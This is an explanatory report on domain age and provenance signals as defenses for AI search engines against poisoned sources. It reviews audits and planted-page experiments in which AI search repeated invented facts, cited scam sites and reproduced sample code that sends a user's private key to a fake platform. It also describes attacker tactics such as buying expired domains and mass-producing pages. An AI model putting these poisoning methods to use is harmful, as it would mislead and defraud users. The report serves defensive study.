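# Domain age and provenance signals as defenses for retrieval-augmented AI systems

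## How AI search picks sources, and what records a domain leaves

An AI search engine answers a question by searching the live web, passing some of the pages it finds to a language model, and returning a written answer, usually with links to its sources. ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way. They are examples of retrieval-augmented systems, which fetch documents for each query and use a language model to write an answer from them.

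Anyone can publish a page for an AI search system to find. A person who wants a false claim repeated can register a domain name and put up a site that looks like a clinic's or a newspaper's. The attacker controls the site's content, but other people keep records of when the registration began, which certificates the domain has received, and which sites link to it. Such records about a page's origin, kept outside the page itself, are called provenance signals. The best known is domain age, the time since the domain name's current registration began.

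Security researchers have long treated a young domain as a warning sign. Older domains are generally considered more trustworthy, as Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues observe in *WHOIS Right?* (2024), and malicious domains tend to be short-lived and used soon after registration. It is much less clear whether domain age would help protect an AI search engine, because few people have tested it there and most of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as phishing detection and web spam.

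Domain age is mainly relevant to the threat of false or harmful content on a source that the attacker controls. Such a source is usually a maliciously registered domain, which is one registered to do harm, rather than a legitimate domain that an intruder has taken over. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who owns several websites and can change anything on them, but cannot see the search system's intermediate steps. This attacker wants to get a link into the answer, but one who wants to insert a false claim has the same powers.

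*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies articles that ordinary account holders post on established platforms. The domain's registration date is the platform's, so it would be the same whether the post was honest or not. Laboratory attacks such as PoisonedRAG bypass the web by putting texts directly into the system's document store.

### One query, from question to citation

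Suppose a user asks whether kelp tablets can replace thyroid medication, and an attacker has published a page on the invented domain thyroidfacts.example claiming that they can. Chen and colleagues surveyed five commercial and five open-source AI search products, and ran the open-source ones on their own machines to read the server logs. They divide the work into three phases.

In the first stage, understanding, the language model decides whether the question needs a web search and rewrites it into one or more search queries, such as "kelp levothyroxine interaction" or "iodine supplement hypothyroidism". Eight of the ten products clearly rewrite queries. An attacker who can guess the rewritten wording can fill a page with it. The system hasn't retrieved any domains at this stage, so there are no domain records to check.

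In the next step, retrieval, the system sends the rewritten queries to an outside search service, such as Google or Tavily, or to its own index, and gets back a list of candidate pages. Some products can restrict the search to a curated set of domains. If thyroidfacts.example is among the candidates, the attacker's page has entered the system. This is the first point where the system has a domain name it could check against outside records.

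The system then scores the candidates again and drops some. Chen and colleagues describe this re-ranking as a filter for relevance, while Liu and colleagues describe a score for relevance and credibility. Such a score could use a domain's registration date, the date of its first certificate or its number of incoming links. As Liu and colleagues complain, operators reveal little about how they select citations, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether any product uses domain age.

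In the last phase, summarizing, the model receives the remaining passages, writes an answer and attaches citations. An attacker can still interfere through text written to hijack the model's attention. A defender can, for instance, place the domain's registration date next to each passage so the model can take it into account.

Retrieval, citation and use in the answer are separate events. A system may fetch a page and never cite it, or cite it and take almost nothing from it. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction from earlier studies. It matters for judging defenses, because keeping a false page out of the citation list does not prove that its content stayed out of the answer.

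Chen and colleagues also measured how much each phase filters out. They ran 11,800 search terms through Google, used classifiers to find pages that relied on known ranking tricks, and assembled 1,000 query-page pairs, each with a manipulative page. They then put each query to nine AI search systems three times. The understanding phase stopped 15.7% of the attacks that reached it, retrieval 98.2% and summarizing 85.2%. Multiplying the shares that got through (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) gives about 0.2%, hence the paper's headline figure of 99.78% blocked.

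The retrieval figure can overstate how well a system detects bad pages, because Chen and colleagues counted a page as blocked whenever it failed to appear among the retrieved results. They had chosen the pages because Google ranked them for the original wording, so a system that rewrites the query or uses a different search service will miss many of them without having detected anything wrong. The test pages also relied on old tricks such as keyword stuffing and link farms (networks of poor sites that link to one another), which differ from an attack that uses a new, well-written page to directly answer a question about kelp.

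### The life of one domain

Suppose the attacker registers thyroidfacts.example on 3 March 2024. Nobody has held the name before, and the rules for .com apply to it.

To register a domain, the buyer, or registrant, pays a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy. The registrar sends the order to the registry, the organisation that manages all domains with a given ending, such as Verisign for .com. The registry creates the domain and records its creation date. The registrant can later update contact details and server settings but cannot edit the creation date. Registries for generic endings such as .com operate under contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, while national organisations run country-code endings such as .uk and .fr.

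Anyone can look up that date through one of two protocols. WHOIS, which dates from 1982, returns plain text in whatever layout the server's operator chooses. RDAP, from 2015, returns structured data that a program can parse. Fernandez and colleagues describe the RDAP procedure. A program first fetches a file from IANA, the authority at the top of the naming system, to find the right registry's server. It then queries that server about the domain. The registry's reply is normally enough to establish the domain's age, but the program can follow a referral to the registrar if it needs fuller details.

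The domain's next trace is its first record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into network addresses. Once the owner assigns name servers, the domain appears in the registry's zone file, which lists all the active names under a given ending. Registries for generic endings give researchers daily copies. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues point out in *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (2016) that a registered name without name servers stays off the list. An owner can therefore hold a domain for months without it appearing there, while its age accumulates. Some companies also collect passive DNS data, which are logs of real lookups recorded by sensors around the internet. These logs show when a sensor first recorded a lookup of the name.

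For encrypted connections the site needs a certificate, a signed file that ties the domain to a cryptographic key. Certificates leave the most tamper-resistant trace of all, because of a system called Certificate Transparency. The project's own website, Certificate Transparency, explains the sequence:

1. The owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by having the applicant publish a random value in its DNS records.
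2. The authority makes a precertificate. It contains everything that the final certificate will, plus an extension that makes browsers reject it. The final certificate has to carry proof of logging, so something has to go into the log first.
3. The authority submits the precertificate to several public logs. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours.
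4. The authority builds the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.

Each log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of every certificate, combines pairs of fingerprints into new ones, and repeats until a single root remains, which the log server signs. Altering an old entry or inserting a backdated one would change the root, and independent monitors compare successive roots to detect such changes. An owner can therefore add a certificate to the history of thyroidfacts.example but cannot delete or backdate one.

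According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, Let's Encrypt splits its logs into segments by the certificates' expiry dates and has wound down an older generation of logs. A search for a domain's first certificate therefore has to cover closed segments as well as current ones, or rely on a third party that kept copies.

Crawlers then visit the site. A search engine stores the date of its first visit, usually for its own use, and a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may save a dated copy. The owner can request or block these visits but cannot backdate them.

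Other sites may eventually link to the domain, and those links become part of the link graph, a network in which sites or pages are points and hyperlinks are arrows between them. There is no official copy, so each search engine or research group builds its own by crawling. The attacker cannot edit strangers' pages but can set up more sites that link to the domain, which is how a link farm works. Changes in these records can also be informative. *DomainHarvester* (2024), a system for finding trustworthy but rarely visited domains, labels a domain untrustworthy if its name servers change between two crawls, its certificate has expired, or its incoming links fall sharply.

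Suppose the attacker lets the registration expire on 3 March 2025. Lauinger and colleagues describe what usually happens to a .com name. The registry provisionally renews it and gives the registrar up to 45 days to cancel. Cancellation starts a 30-day redemption period, during which the previous owner can still recover the name. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registries to disable the name's DNS during this period and show its status in the public registration record. Five days after the period ends, the registry deletes the domain and anyone can register it. The whole process can take 80 days, but registrars often cancel sooner.

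When a new buyer registers thyroidfacts.example on 22 May 2025, the registry gives it a new creation date, so its recorded age restarts at zero. Expired names change hands often enough to affect any rule based on age. Lauinger and colleagues tracked 7.4 million domains in 2015 and 2016 and found that new registrants took about 20% of expired .com names within 300 days. Names registered for nine years or more were about three times as likely to be taken by a new registrant as names that lapsed after one year.

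Transferring a domain from one registrar to another does not change its creation date. Hollenbeck's *EPP Domain Name Mapping* (2009), the technical standard registrars use to communicate with registries, has separate fields for creation and for the latest transfer. Its sample record shows a domain created in April 1999 and transferred in April 2000. Lauinger and colleagues note that private sales and auctions can also preserve the original date. An old creation date therefore doesn't show that the current owner has had the domain for long, and people who repurpose old domains rely on this.

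### Five dates for the same page

By now thyroidfacts.example has at least five dates attached to it, and writers on the subject often blur them.

| Date | Who keeps it | What the owner can do to it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current registration | Registry and registrar | Reset it by letting the name lapse and registering again; cannot backdate it | 22 May 2025 |
| First observation | Whoever runs the sensor, crawler or scanner | Delay it by keeping the domain unused | 5 March 2024 |
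| First certificate | Public certificate logs | Delay it; cannot delete or backdate it | 4 March 2024 |
| First archive capture | A web archive | Request or discourage a capture; cannot backdate it | 20 April 2024 |
| Claimed publication date | The page itself | Write anything | 12 June 2019 |

In December 2026, the page is therefore a year and a half old by its registration, two years and nine months old by its first certificate, and about seven and a half years old by its printed date. Only the printed date is false, but the first certificate, from March 2024, was issued to the previous owner. Certificates and other records can outlast the registration behind them. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines some 675,000 such records in the web's certificate system.

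These dates sometimes conflict in real data. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) defines a domain's age as the number of days from its WHOIS creation date to the day when VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, first recorded it. For some domains the result was negative because VirusTotal had recorded them before their WHOIS creation date. Re-registration would produce this pattern. The study excluded these domains, along with those that had no creation date. That is reasonable when measuring age, but an AI search engine still has to handle such domains when they appear in its results.

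Combining dates can recover some of a domain's lost history. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), which concerns websites that load code from other people's domains, proposes blocking requests to any domain registered after a chosen cutoff. A defender can get the registration date from WHOIS or infer it from passive DNS. The paper adds that a modified rule could separate brand-new domains from previously observed ones that expired and were then registered by someone else. An AI search engine could make the same distinction by comparing certificate and registration dates. A 2024 certificate on a domain registered in 2025 suggests that the domain changed hands, while dates a day apart suggest a new site.

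### Gaps in the registration data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led registrars to hide most personal details about registrants, so a lookup rarely shows who owns a domain. The IETF's *RDAP JSON Responses* (2021), which defines the format of RDAP replies, provides the status labels "private", "removed" and "obscured" for such data. Defenders have largely lost the ability to tell from the owner's name that one person registered forty health sites on the same afternoon. Dates are still available much more often. Among the 55 million domains that Fernandez and colleagues sampled in December 2022, only 2.2% had at least one record without a usable creation date.

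A domain's creation date can also differ between records. Fernandez and colleagues compared WHOIS and RDAP records from registries and registrars and found conflicting creation dates for 5.7% of domains. In 84% of those cases the gap was under two days, which would hardly affect a 30-day rule. The rest, a little under 1% of all domains, had larger gaps, some of which resulted from individual companies' practices. One registrar listed creation dates a month earlier than the registry's, probably because it let customers cancel within 30 days and delayed the official registration until then. Such a domain could be 31 days old in one record and one day old in the other.

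Part of the problem is that "creation date" had no precise meaning in WHOIS. The RDAP standard has separate labels for a first registration, a later registration, a registration after deletion from the registry, and a transfer between registrars. If every registry filled them in consistently, a single lookup would show whether a domain had been registered before. The WHOIS databases that Lauinger and colleagues queried held data only on the current registration.

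ICANN (2025) made RDAP the definitive source for generic endings on 28 January 2025 and ended the general obligation to run the older WHOIS protocol. A month earlier, ICANN (2024) had warned registries and registrars that conformance with the RDAP specifications was "still very low". By September 2025, 374 generic endings had no WHOIS service, according to *The current state of RDAP* (2026), an overview on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. A detector that relies on WHOIS alone will find nothing for those endings, and its designers should make sure that it does not treat an empty reply as evidence that a domain is safe.

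Country-code domains are the larger gap. ICANN's contracts do not bind them, and in the survey by Fernandez and colleagues only 9% of country-code endings offered RDAP. APNIC puts the share at about 60% in early 2026, but that includes servers missing from IANA's official list, which a program following the standard procedure would not find. Lookups fail even for the sort of domains that researchers study most. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a dataset of 2,672 mostly unreliable news and information sites, has registration dates for 87% of them and lacks dates for the other 347 because of server errors or missing records. An AI search engine that treats unknown dates as suspicious will penalise national websites for their registry's policy, but one that ignores them gives attackers a reason to pick endings that publish no dates.

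Query limits are the last practical obstacle, though probably the easiest to solve. Some registrars block addresses that send too many lookups. Lauinger and colleagues deliberately kept to cautious rates of one lookup every two seconds from each network address, and one every 20 seconds for .org. At the faster rate, checking ten candidate pages one after another would add about 20 seconds to an answer. To avoid this delay, an operator would store dates in advance, query only for unfamiliar domains, and refresh the stored dates periodically to catch re-registrations. The system as a whole handles plenty of automated traffic, with generic registries reporting around 65 billion RDAP queries in August 2025.

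### False positives and base rates

If registration dates are available and correct, an AI search engine could discard every newly registered domain, often defined as one registered within the past 30 days, though studies differ. Judging this rule requires knowing the share of malicious domains it removes, its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate sources it wrongly flags), and the base rate (the share of all sources under consideration that are malicious or unreliable).

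In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 candidate domains are malicious, a base rate of 1%. The rule flags 60 of those 100 and, with a false-positive rate of 2%, also flags 198 of the 9,900 legitimate domains. Of the 258 domains it discards, 198 (77%) are legitimate.

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of malicious domains that the rule flags and *f* the false-positive rate, then the malicious share of everything flagged is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same rule, that share rises to 77% at a base rate of 10%, and to 97% on a test set in which half of the domains are malicious. A detector can therefore perform very well in a phishing study even if most of the pages it removes from the results of an ordinary search about thyroid medication are legitimate.

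## Audits of the sources that deployed AI search engines cite

The base rate for AI search has to come from live products. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot, and to ordinary Google and Bing for comparison. About 13,000 were keywords trending in the United States between 16 July and 10 August 2025, about 40,500 were questions Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 came from a collection of controversial Quora questions. The researchers did not choose any of the queries to lead to a malicious site.

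They then looked up every cited domain in VirusTotal, which gathers verdicts from 97 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it. Of the 125,555 domains, 439 met this threshold. The paper reports this as 0.36%, although it works out to 0.35%, and an appendix gives 646 domains at the same threshold without explaining the difference. The two counts put the rate between roughly one domain in 300 and one in 200.

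AI search did about as well as ordinary search on this measure. The six AI products ranged from 0.23% for Perplexity to 0.34% for Copilot and Grok, compared with 0.23% for Google's ordinary results and 0.42% for Bing's. The AI products did no better overall even though they cited fewer domains, an average of 3.4 per answer against 7.3 on a page of ordinary results.

The most frequently cited tenth of the malicious domains accounted for 59% of all malicious citations, and one domain appeared 137 times. Different engines also tended to return the same malicious domains for the same query. A blocklist of about 44 domains would have removed more than half of the malicious citations without checking registration dates, if someone had identified those domains in time. An age check would be most useful for domains too new to be on any blocklist.

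This audit is also most likely to miss those domains, because it counts a fresh site that no vendor has examined as safe. It also counts sites that are merely wrong as safe. The invented page recommending kelp tablets in place of thyroid medication contains no malware or password prompt, so security vendors would have no particular reason to flag it.

Zhang and colleagues matched the domains against databases of website categories, traffic, news reliability and security, but published no registration dates, so their audit cannot show how many of the 439 an age rule would have caught. Only 45% to 57% of the domains each AI product cited appeared in Tranco, a public ranking of popular sites. An engine that accepted only ranked domains would therefore have discarded about half of its sources to remove the malicious ones, which made up well under 1%.

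### Queries built from known malicious sites

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, started with malicious sites and built queries from them. They gathered about 24,000 addresses from three threat databases during 2024 and kept those that still worked, had valid certificates and allowed crawling. They removed pages that hackers had placed on otherwise harmless domains, then drew 100 sites at random from the 325 that remained.

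GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each site's title and headings and produced five keywords, such as "MetaMask, crypto wallet, blockchain apps, gateway, recovery mode". The researchers typed each list into ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, Grok, TextCortex and two Chinese assistants, Doubao and Kimi. They checked the results by hand, using scam-detection services for help, and graded each answer by the worst site in it:

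- High risk: the answer cites a malicious site without a warning.
- Medium risk: the answer cites one but warns the user or points to the official site.
- Low risk: a malicious site appears only in the longer list of pages consulted.

The paper reports that 47% of answers were risky, though its table adds up to 337 of 700, or 48%. The often-repeated figure of 34% for answers that directly cite harmful content combines the high and medium grades, so it includes answers with warnings. High-risk answers alone made up 24%, ranging from 10% for Doubao to 41% for Grok, with ChatGPT at 12%. Luo and colleagues recount that in November 2024 a developer lost about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT Search that sent a private key to a fake cryptocurrency service.

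An audit of ChatGPT gives different results depending on whether it counts pages retrieved or pages cited. Malicious sites appeared in 61 of ChatGPT's 100 responses, but in 40 of those they appeared only in the list of pages consulted. ChatGPT cited 13.2% of the risky pages it listed, while Perplexity Pro cited 70.7%. Something between retrieval and citation evidently kept ChatGPT from citing most of the risky pages, though it may not have involved domain records.

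The researchers also had GPT-4o turn each keyword list into an ordinary question. They conclude that natural wording generally makes answers safer. Risky answers fell from 337 to 307, but high-risk answers fell only from 169 to 165. ChatGPT, Perplexity, TextCortex and Copilot improved, while Grok, Doubao and Kimi got worse.

Pasting in a suspicious address and asking about it was more dangerous. Of 53 addresses that ChatGPT had previously left in its source list, 18 produced a high-risk answer when the researchers asked about them directly. Kimi gave a high-risk answer for every address it could open. When a user pastes in an address, the system has the domain name before it retrieves anything, so it could check the registration record first.

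These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that AI search systems blocked 99.78% of manipulated pages, but the two teams counted different things. Chen and colleagues followed one chosen page through each system, whereas Luo and colleagues counted any malicious page that appeared, whether or not it had supplied the keywords. An engine can miss the site that supplied the keywords and still cite another scam of the same kind.

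The paper does not report the ages of the sites in its audit, even though the same team built a URL detector that uses domain age as an input. The sampling also makes those ages risky to guess. Removing hacked pages left mostly domains that criminals had registered themselves, which makes an age rule look more effective. But sites also had to be still online, and some of the addresses came from lists covering all of 2024, so the sample favours sites that lasted, which are likely to be older. The audit therefore cannot show how many of its high-risk answers a 30-day rule would have prevented.

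### Fake and abandoned shops

Companies that sell protection against online fraud have run several of the newer audits. They have a commercial interest in finding a problem, but they also test the questions scammers care about.

In September 2026, Podqi, which protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites for 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test. Two rounds of questions produced 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in about 9% overall.

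Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, including warnings to avoid it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers that mentioned a risky site recommended it as a place to buy, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Combined with the overall rate, this means about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. Antipov describes a case in which Perplexity called an unrelated website the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

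The rate depended heavily on the question. It reached 16% for questions about international delivery and regional sites, and was about half as high for well-known brands as for small ones. It also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of the audit in the same month, so any single figure may soon be out of date.

Podqi's definition of a risky site covered shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains that a scammer could later take over. An age rule would treat these groups differently. An impostor shop may well be new, but an abandoned domain can be decades old, and a scammer who buys it before the registration lapses keeps the original registration date. Neither Antipov nor Landymore gives registration dates or says how many sites fell into each group, so readers cannot tell from the published results how many of the risky answers an age rule would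 have changed.

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported individual cases of ChatGPT linking to clones of two British retailers' websites, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). The retailers were Russell & Bromley, which sells shoes and bags, and the furnishings chain Dunelm. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment and delivered nothing. Their names included "therussellbromleyofficial" and "russellandbromleylondon".

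There is no count of how many questions Ask Silver tried, so its report shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and was absorbed by Next, another retailer, which left shoppers searching for a brand with no official website. Ask Silver thinks the scammers were exploiting that gap. If they registered the clones after the collapse, the domains were at most about five months old in early June. In that case, a six-month cutoff would have flagged them all, while a 30-day cutoff could have missed most of them. But TechSpot gives no registration dates, and the clones could predate the collapse, since scammers also cloned Dunelm, which is still trading.

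Domain age would probably be more useful here if combined with the claims on the page. A five-month-old domain is unremarkable for a new shop but much stranger for a site presented as the official store of a long-established brand.

For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, Netcraft, a security company that sells anti-phishing services, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. The 2,905 responses contained 20,706 links, and 1.7% of the responses included malicious links.

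### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published an audit in *Politico* of election answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. The prompts involved twelve partisan sites that resemble local news outlets, six leaning left and six leaning right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself. Only one answer told the reader that a cited site was partisan.

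ChatGPT had the highest rate at 70.8% and Grok the lowest at 29.2%. If the 168 answers were split evenly among the seven products, each rate would be based on about 24 answers. One answer would then change a rate by about four percentage points, so the order of the products in the middle of the table means very little.

Unlike a phishing page, this kind of site may report accurately, and the complaint is that it conceals whose interests it serves. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the audit's description of "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". NewsGuard has a commercial interest too, since it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The difference need not reflect any preference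 in the chatbots, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks were publishing much more often.

A registration date is available for one site of this kind, the Alaska Independent. The Juneau Independent, a local newspaper in Alaska with a similar name, reported that the site was registered on 30 May 2026, about five months before the midterm elections. The domain was 69 days old when the newspaper wrote about it on 7 August and 118 days old when NewsGuard published its audit. A 30-day rule would have stopped flagging it at the end of June, and a 90-day rule at the end of August. A 180-day rule would still have flagged it on election day.

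That is one domain, and it may not have been among the twelve sites in the audit, which Novaknown does not list. The article also gives no dates for the others. NewsGuard's percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how many citations an age rule would have prevented.

The Alaskan case also shows that a domain's age gives readers little information about a source. The newspaper's reporters traced The Alaska Independent to American Independent Media, and a rival site, The Alaska Navigator, to the Republican-aligned group One Nation. A voter reading a chatbot's answer needed to know about this ownership. A label giving the domain's age would have shown only that the publication was new, which would also be true of an honest local paper launched the same week.

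### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | Questions | What counted as bad | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Trending searches and related questions | Domain flagged by two or more security vendors | Distinct domains | 0.35% |
| Netcraft, undated | Login pages of large banks and retail brands | Malicious link | Answers | 1.7% |
| Podqi, September 2026 | Where to buy 151 brands | Impostor shop, suspected counterfeit seller or abandoned domain | Answers | 9% |
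| Luo and colleagues, winter 2024–25 | Keywords from 100 malicious sites | Malicious site cited or listed as consulted | Answers | 48% |
| NewsGuard, published September 2026 | Election prompts involving twelve partisan sites | Partisan site resembling local news | Answers | 48% |

The reported rates differ partly because some audits count answers and others count links. An answer with seven links counts as bad if any one of them is bad, so the rate per answer will usually be higher than the rate per link. In Netcraft's test, 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 49, contained a malicious link. If each of those answers contained only one, 0.24% of all the links were malicious.

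If a share *p* of citations is malicious and an answer cites *n* domains independently, the chance that it cites at least one malicious domain is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.35% and *n* = 3.4, the average number of domains per answer that Zhang and colleagues found, the chance is about 1.2%. The true figure is probably lower, because a few clean sites such as Wikipedia receive a very large share of the citations.

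The difference in unit explains a factor of about three, far too little to account for the gap between 0.35% and 48%. The choice of questions explains much more. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, ChatGPT returned about 15 pages for each keyword query, and on average about three of them, or a fifth, were risky. When people asked about celebrities and sport, only about one domain in 300 was risky. Searches that use words taken from a scam site lead to parts of the web where scams are common.

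Differing definitions explain some of the rest. The sites in NewsGuard's audit might pass a malware scan, and an abandoned shop may contain nothing harmful yet. The matching 48% figures in the last two rows are a coincidence.

The hypothetical rule from earlier, which flags 60% of malicious domains and 2% of legitimate ones, would give very different results across these audits. Applied to the 125,555 domains from ordinary searches, it would discard about 263 malicious domains and 2,500 legitimate ones, so about 90% of the discarded domains would be legitimate. Applied to result lists in which a fifth of the pages are malicious, it would discard, for every 100 pages, 12 malicious ones and fewer than two legitimate ones. Operators might therefore do better to check domain age only for certain questions, such as where to buy a brand or how to log in to a bank, than to apply one cutoff to every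 search.

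## Experiments that plant new pages for AI search to find

Some researchers and journalists have published invented material and then asked AI search engines about it. They know what they posted and when, and any made-up name or figure that appears in an answer almost certainly came from their pages. Audits can count the bad sites in AI answers, but auditors rarely know how old those sites are.

New pages have done well on topics that no other source covers, and mostly badly where other pages could answer the same question. A BBC reporter got two leading chatbots to repeat a made-up story within a day, while Chen and colleagues found that AI search systems blocked 99.78% of manipulated pages. Competition from other pages probably explains most of the difference. Domain age may matter too, but none of these experiments separates it from the other ways new sites differ from older ones.

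### Topics that no other source covers

In the simplest test, the BBC's Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", with a ranking based on an imaginary 2026 championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, though Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, so one page could easily dominate it.

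Germain put the page on his personal website. Neither article gives the site's age, but a working journalist's site may well be years old, and if so, a rule based on domain age would not have flagged it. The page itself was new, but a domain's registration date doesn't show when a page was added.

Luo and colleagues compared a new domain with a slightly older one. They made up a subject, including an imaginary species, and checked several search engines to confirm that nobody was using the names. They then published a WordPress site about it at hsfaisz.com as the official source. Roughly three weeks later, they launched an imitation at hsfaisz.org. They reused the text and images but reversed certain facts so they could tell which site an answer came from. For example, the first site listed the species as "Least Concern" and the second listed it as "Critically Endangered".

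When asked about the subject, Perplexity treated the imitation as authentic and warned users about the original under all eight model settings tested, which included versions of GPT, Claude and Grok. Only two settings produced answers that also drew on the original's content.

However, the imitation's title included the words "(Official Website)", and its text told readers that the .com site was untrustworthy. A three-week head start did not outweigh those claims, but the test cannot show whether Perplexity gave any weight to age. The eight settings also belong to one product. If they all searched the same index, the results are closer to one test repeated eight times than to eight separate tests.

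If the researchers registered each domain just before launching its site, a 30-day rule would have flagged both sites for the imitation's first nine days or so, then only the imitation for about three weeks, and then neither. A system that compared the two registration dates would have picked the original at any point, unless the attacker had bought an older domain.

In a second test, Luo and colleagues invented a cryptocurrency platform called V50TAIS and published instructions for programmers, with sample code that sent the user's private access key to the platform's server. Perplexity reproduced the code under all eight settings, told users where to insert their key, and gave no warning. The researchers hosted the instructions on a subdomain, docs.v50.site. Subdomains have no registration date of their own, so an age check would have returned the date for v50.site, which the paper does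 not include.

### Fifty thousand pages of invented statistics

The largest planted site is stateglobe.com. Its creator, Metehan Yesilyurt, works at Peec AI. The company sells generative engine optimization (GEO), which means getting AI search engines to cite or repeat a client's content, so it benefits if people believe ChatGPT is easy to influence.

For *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*, Yesilyurt (2026) combined 300 topics, such as how companies divide their search-marketing budgets, with 200 countries, and had a small OpenAI model write a page of statistics for each pair. Nobody checked the numbers. The domain was new, no other site linked to it, and he did not submit it to Google. He added a notice telling human visitors that the site was an experiment, but encoded it so that crawlers would not read it.

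OpenAI's crawler GPTBot found the site's list of pages within minutes and made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. In one three-hour period it made over 5,200 requests, while Google's main crawler made 11 and Perplexity's made two. But GPTBot mainly gathers material for training models, so these requests are not evidence that ChatGPT was using the site in answers. OpenAI's search crawler made only 94 requests in the same three hours, and the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT users made one.

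Later figures are more directly relevant to search. Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, reports about 72,000 visits by that last agent in 30 days. After seven months, the invented numbers had appeared in an academic paper, a Qatari financial group's investment research and an Indian business publication. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*, adds that they also appeared in ChatGPT's answers. He attributes most of the spread to ChatGPT, but the people who quoted the numbers could also have found the site through Google or a link.

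His accounts differ on the number of pages and the cost. The March post gives 60,000 pages and under $10 in model costs, while the October coverage gives about 50,000 pages and $50. He later added 15,000 list articles, which may account for some of the extra cost.

Google indexed nearly all the pages within a week, and the site did well in its search results at first. Two Google updates then cut the site's visibility sharply. The domain was getting older during this time, so age alone cannot explain the drop. Yesilyurt had predicted the drop in March because, in his experience, Google's quality systems take two or three months to catch mass-produced pages.

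By October, more than 330 other domains linked to stateglobe.com, including those of Shopify, DHL and the hosting company Bluehost, according to *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. A rule flagging domains less than 30 days old would have caught the site only until early April, and a 180-day rule only until about the start of September. In October, a system checking the site's age and incoming links would have found a seven-month-old domain with links from well-known companies, some of which the site had earned with invented statistics.

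### When the new site is the honest one

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, ran a test in which the official story appeared on the new domain. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company and built its website, xarumei.com, in about an hour. He then spread three conflicting stories about the company on other sites and questioned AI tools over two months. Almost every tool used some of the false information.

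One of the stories was a supposed question-and-answer session on Reddit that described a founder named Robert Martinez, a Seattle workshop with 11 artisans, and a pricing error that cut a paperweight from $36,000 to $199. Ahrefs chose Reddit because AI answers often cite it. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that Ahrefs described Perplexity and Grok as "fully manipulated" because they repeated the invented founder, city and pricing error.

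An age rule would have made matters worse by flagging the company's own site and accepting the lies posted on Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that the test actually measured which kinds of content do well in AI answers, and that an invented brand has no genuine official site. The objection is fair on the question of deception. But a real start-up in its first month could be in much the same position as xarumei.com, with a new domain, no reputation and detailed posts about it on bigger sites.

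Companies also publish fictional material outside of experiments. ProPublica looked into Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a real company whose website appears to be almost entirely made up. When a reporter searched for an award the company claimed to have won, Google's AI Overview listed the company among the award's notable recipients.

### Posting on sites that AI search already cites

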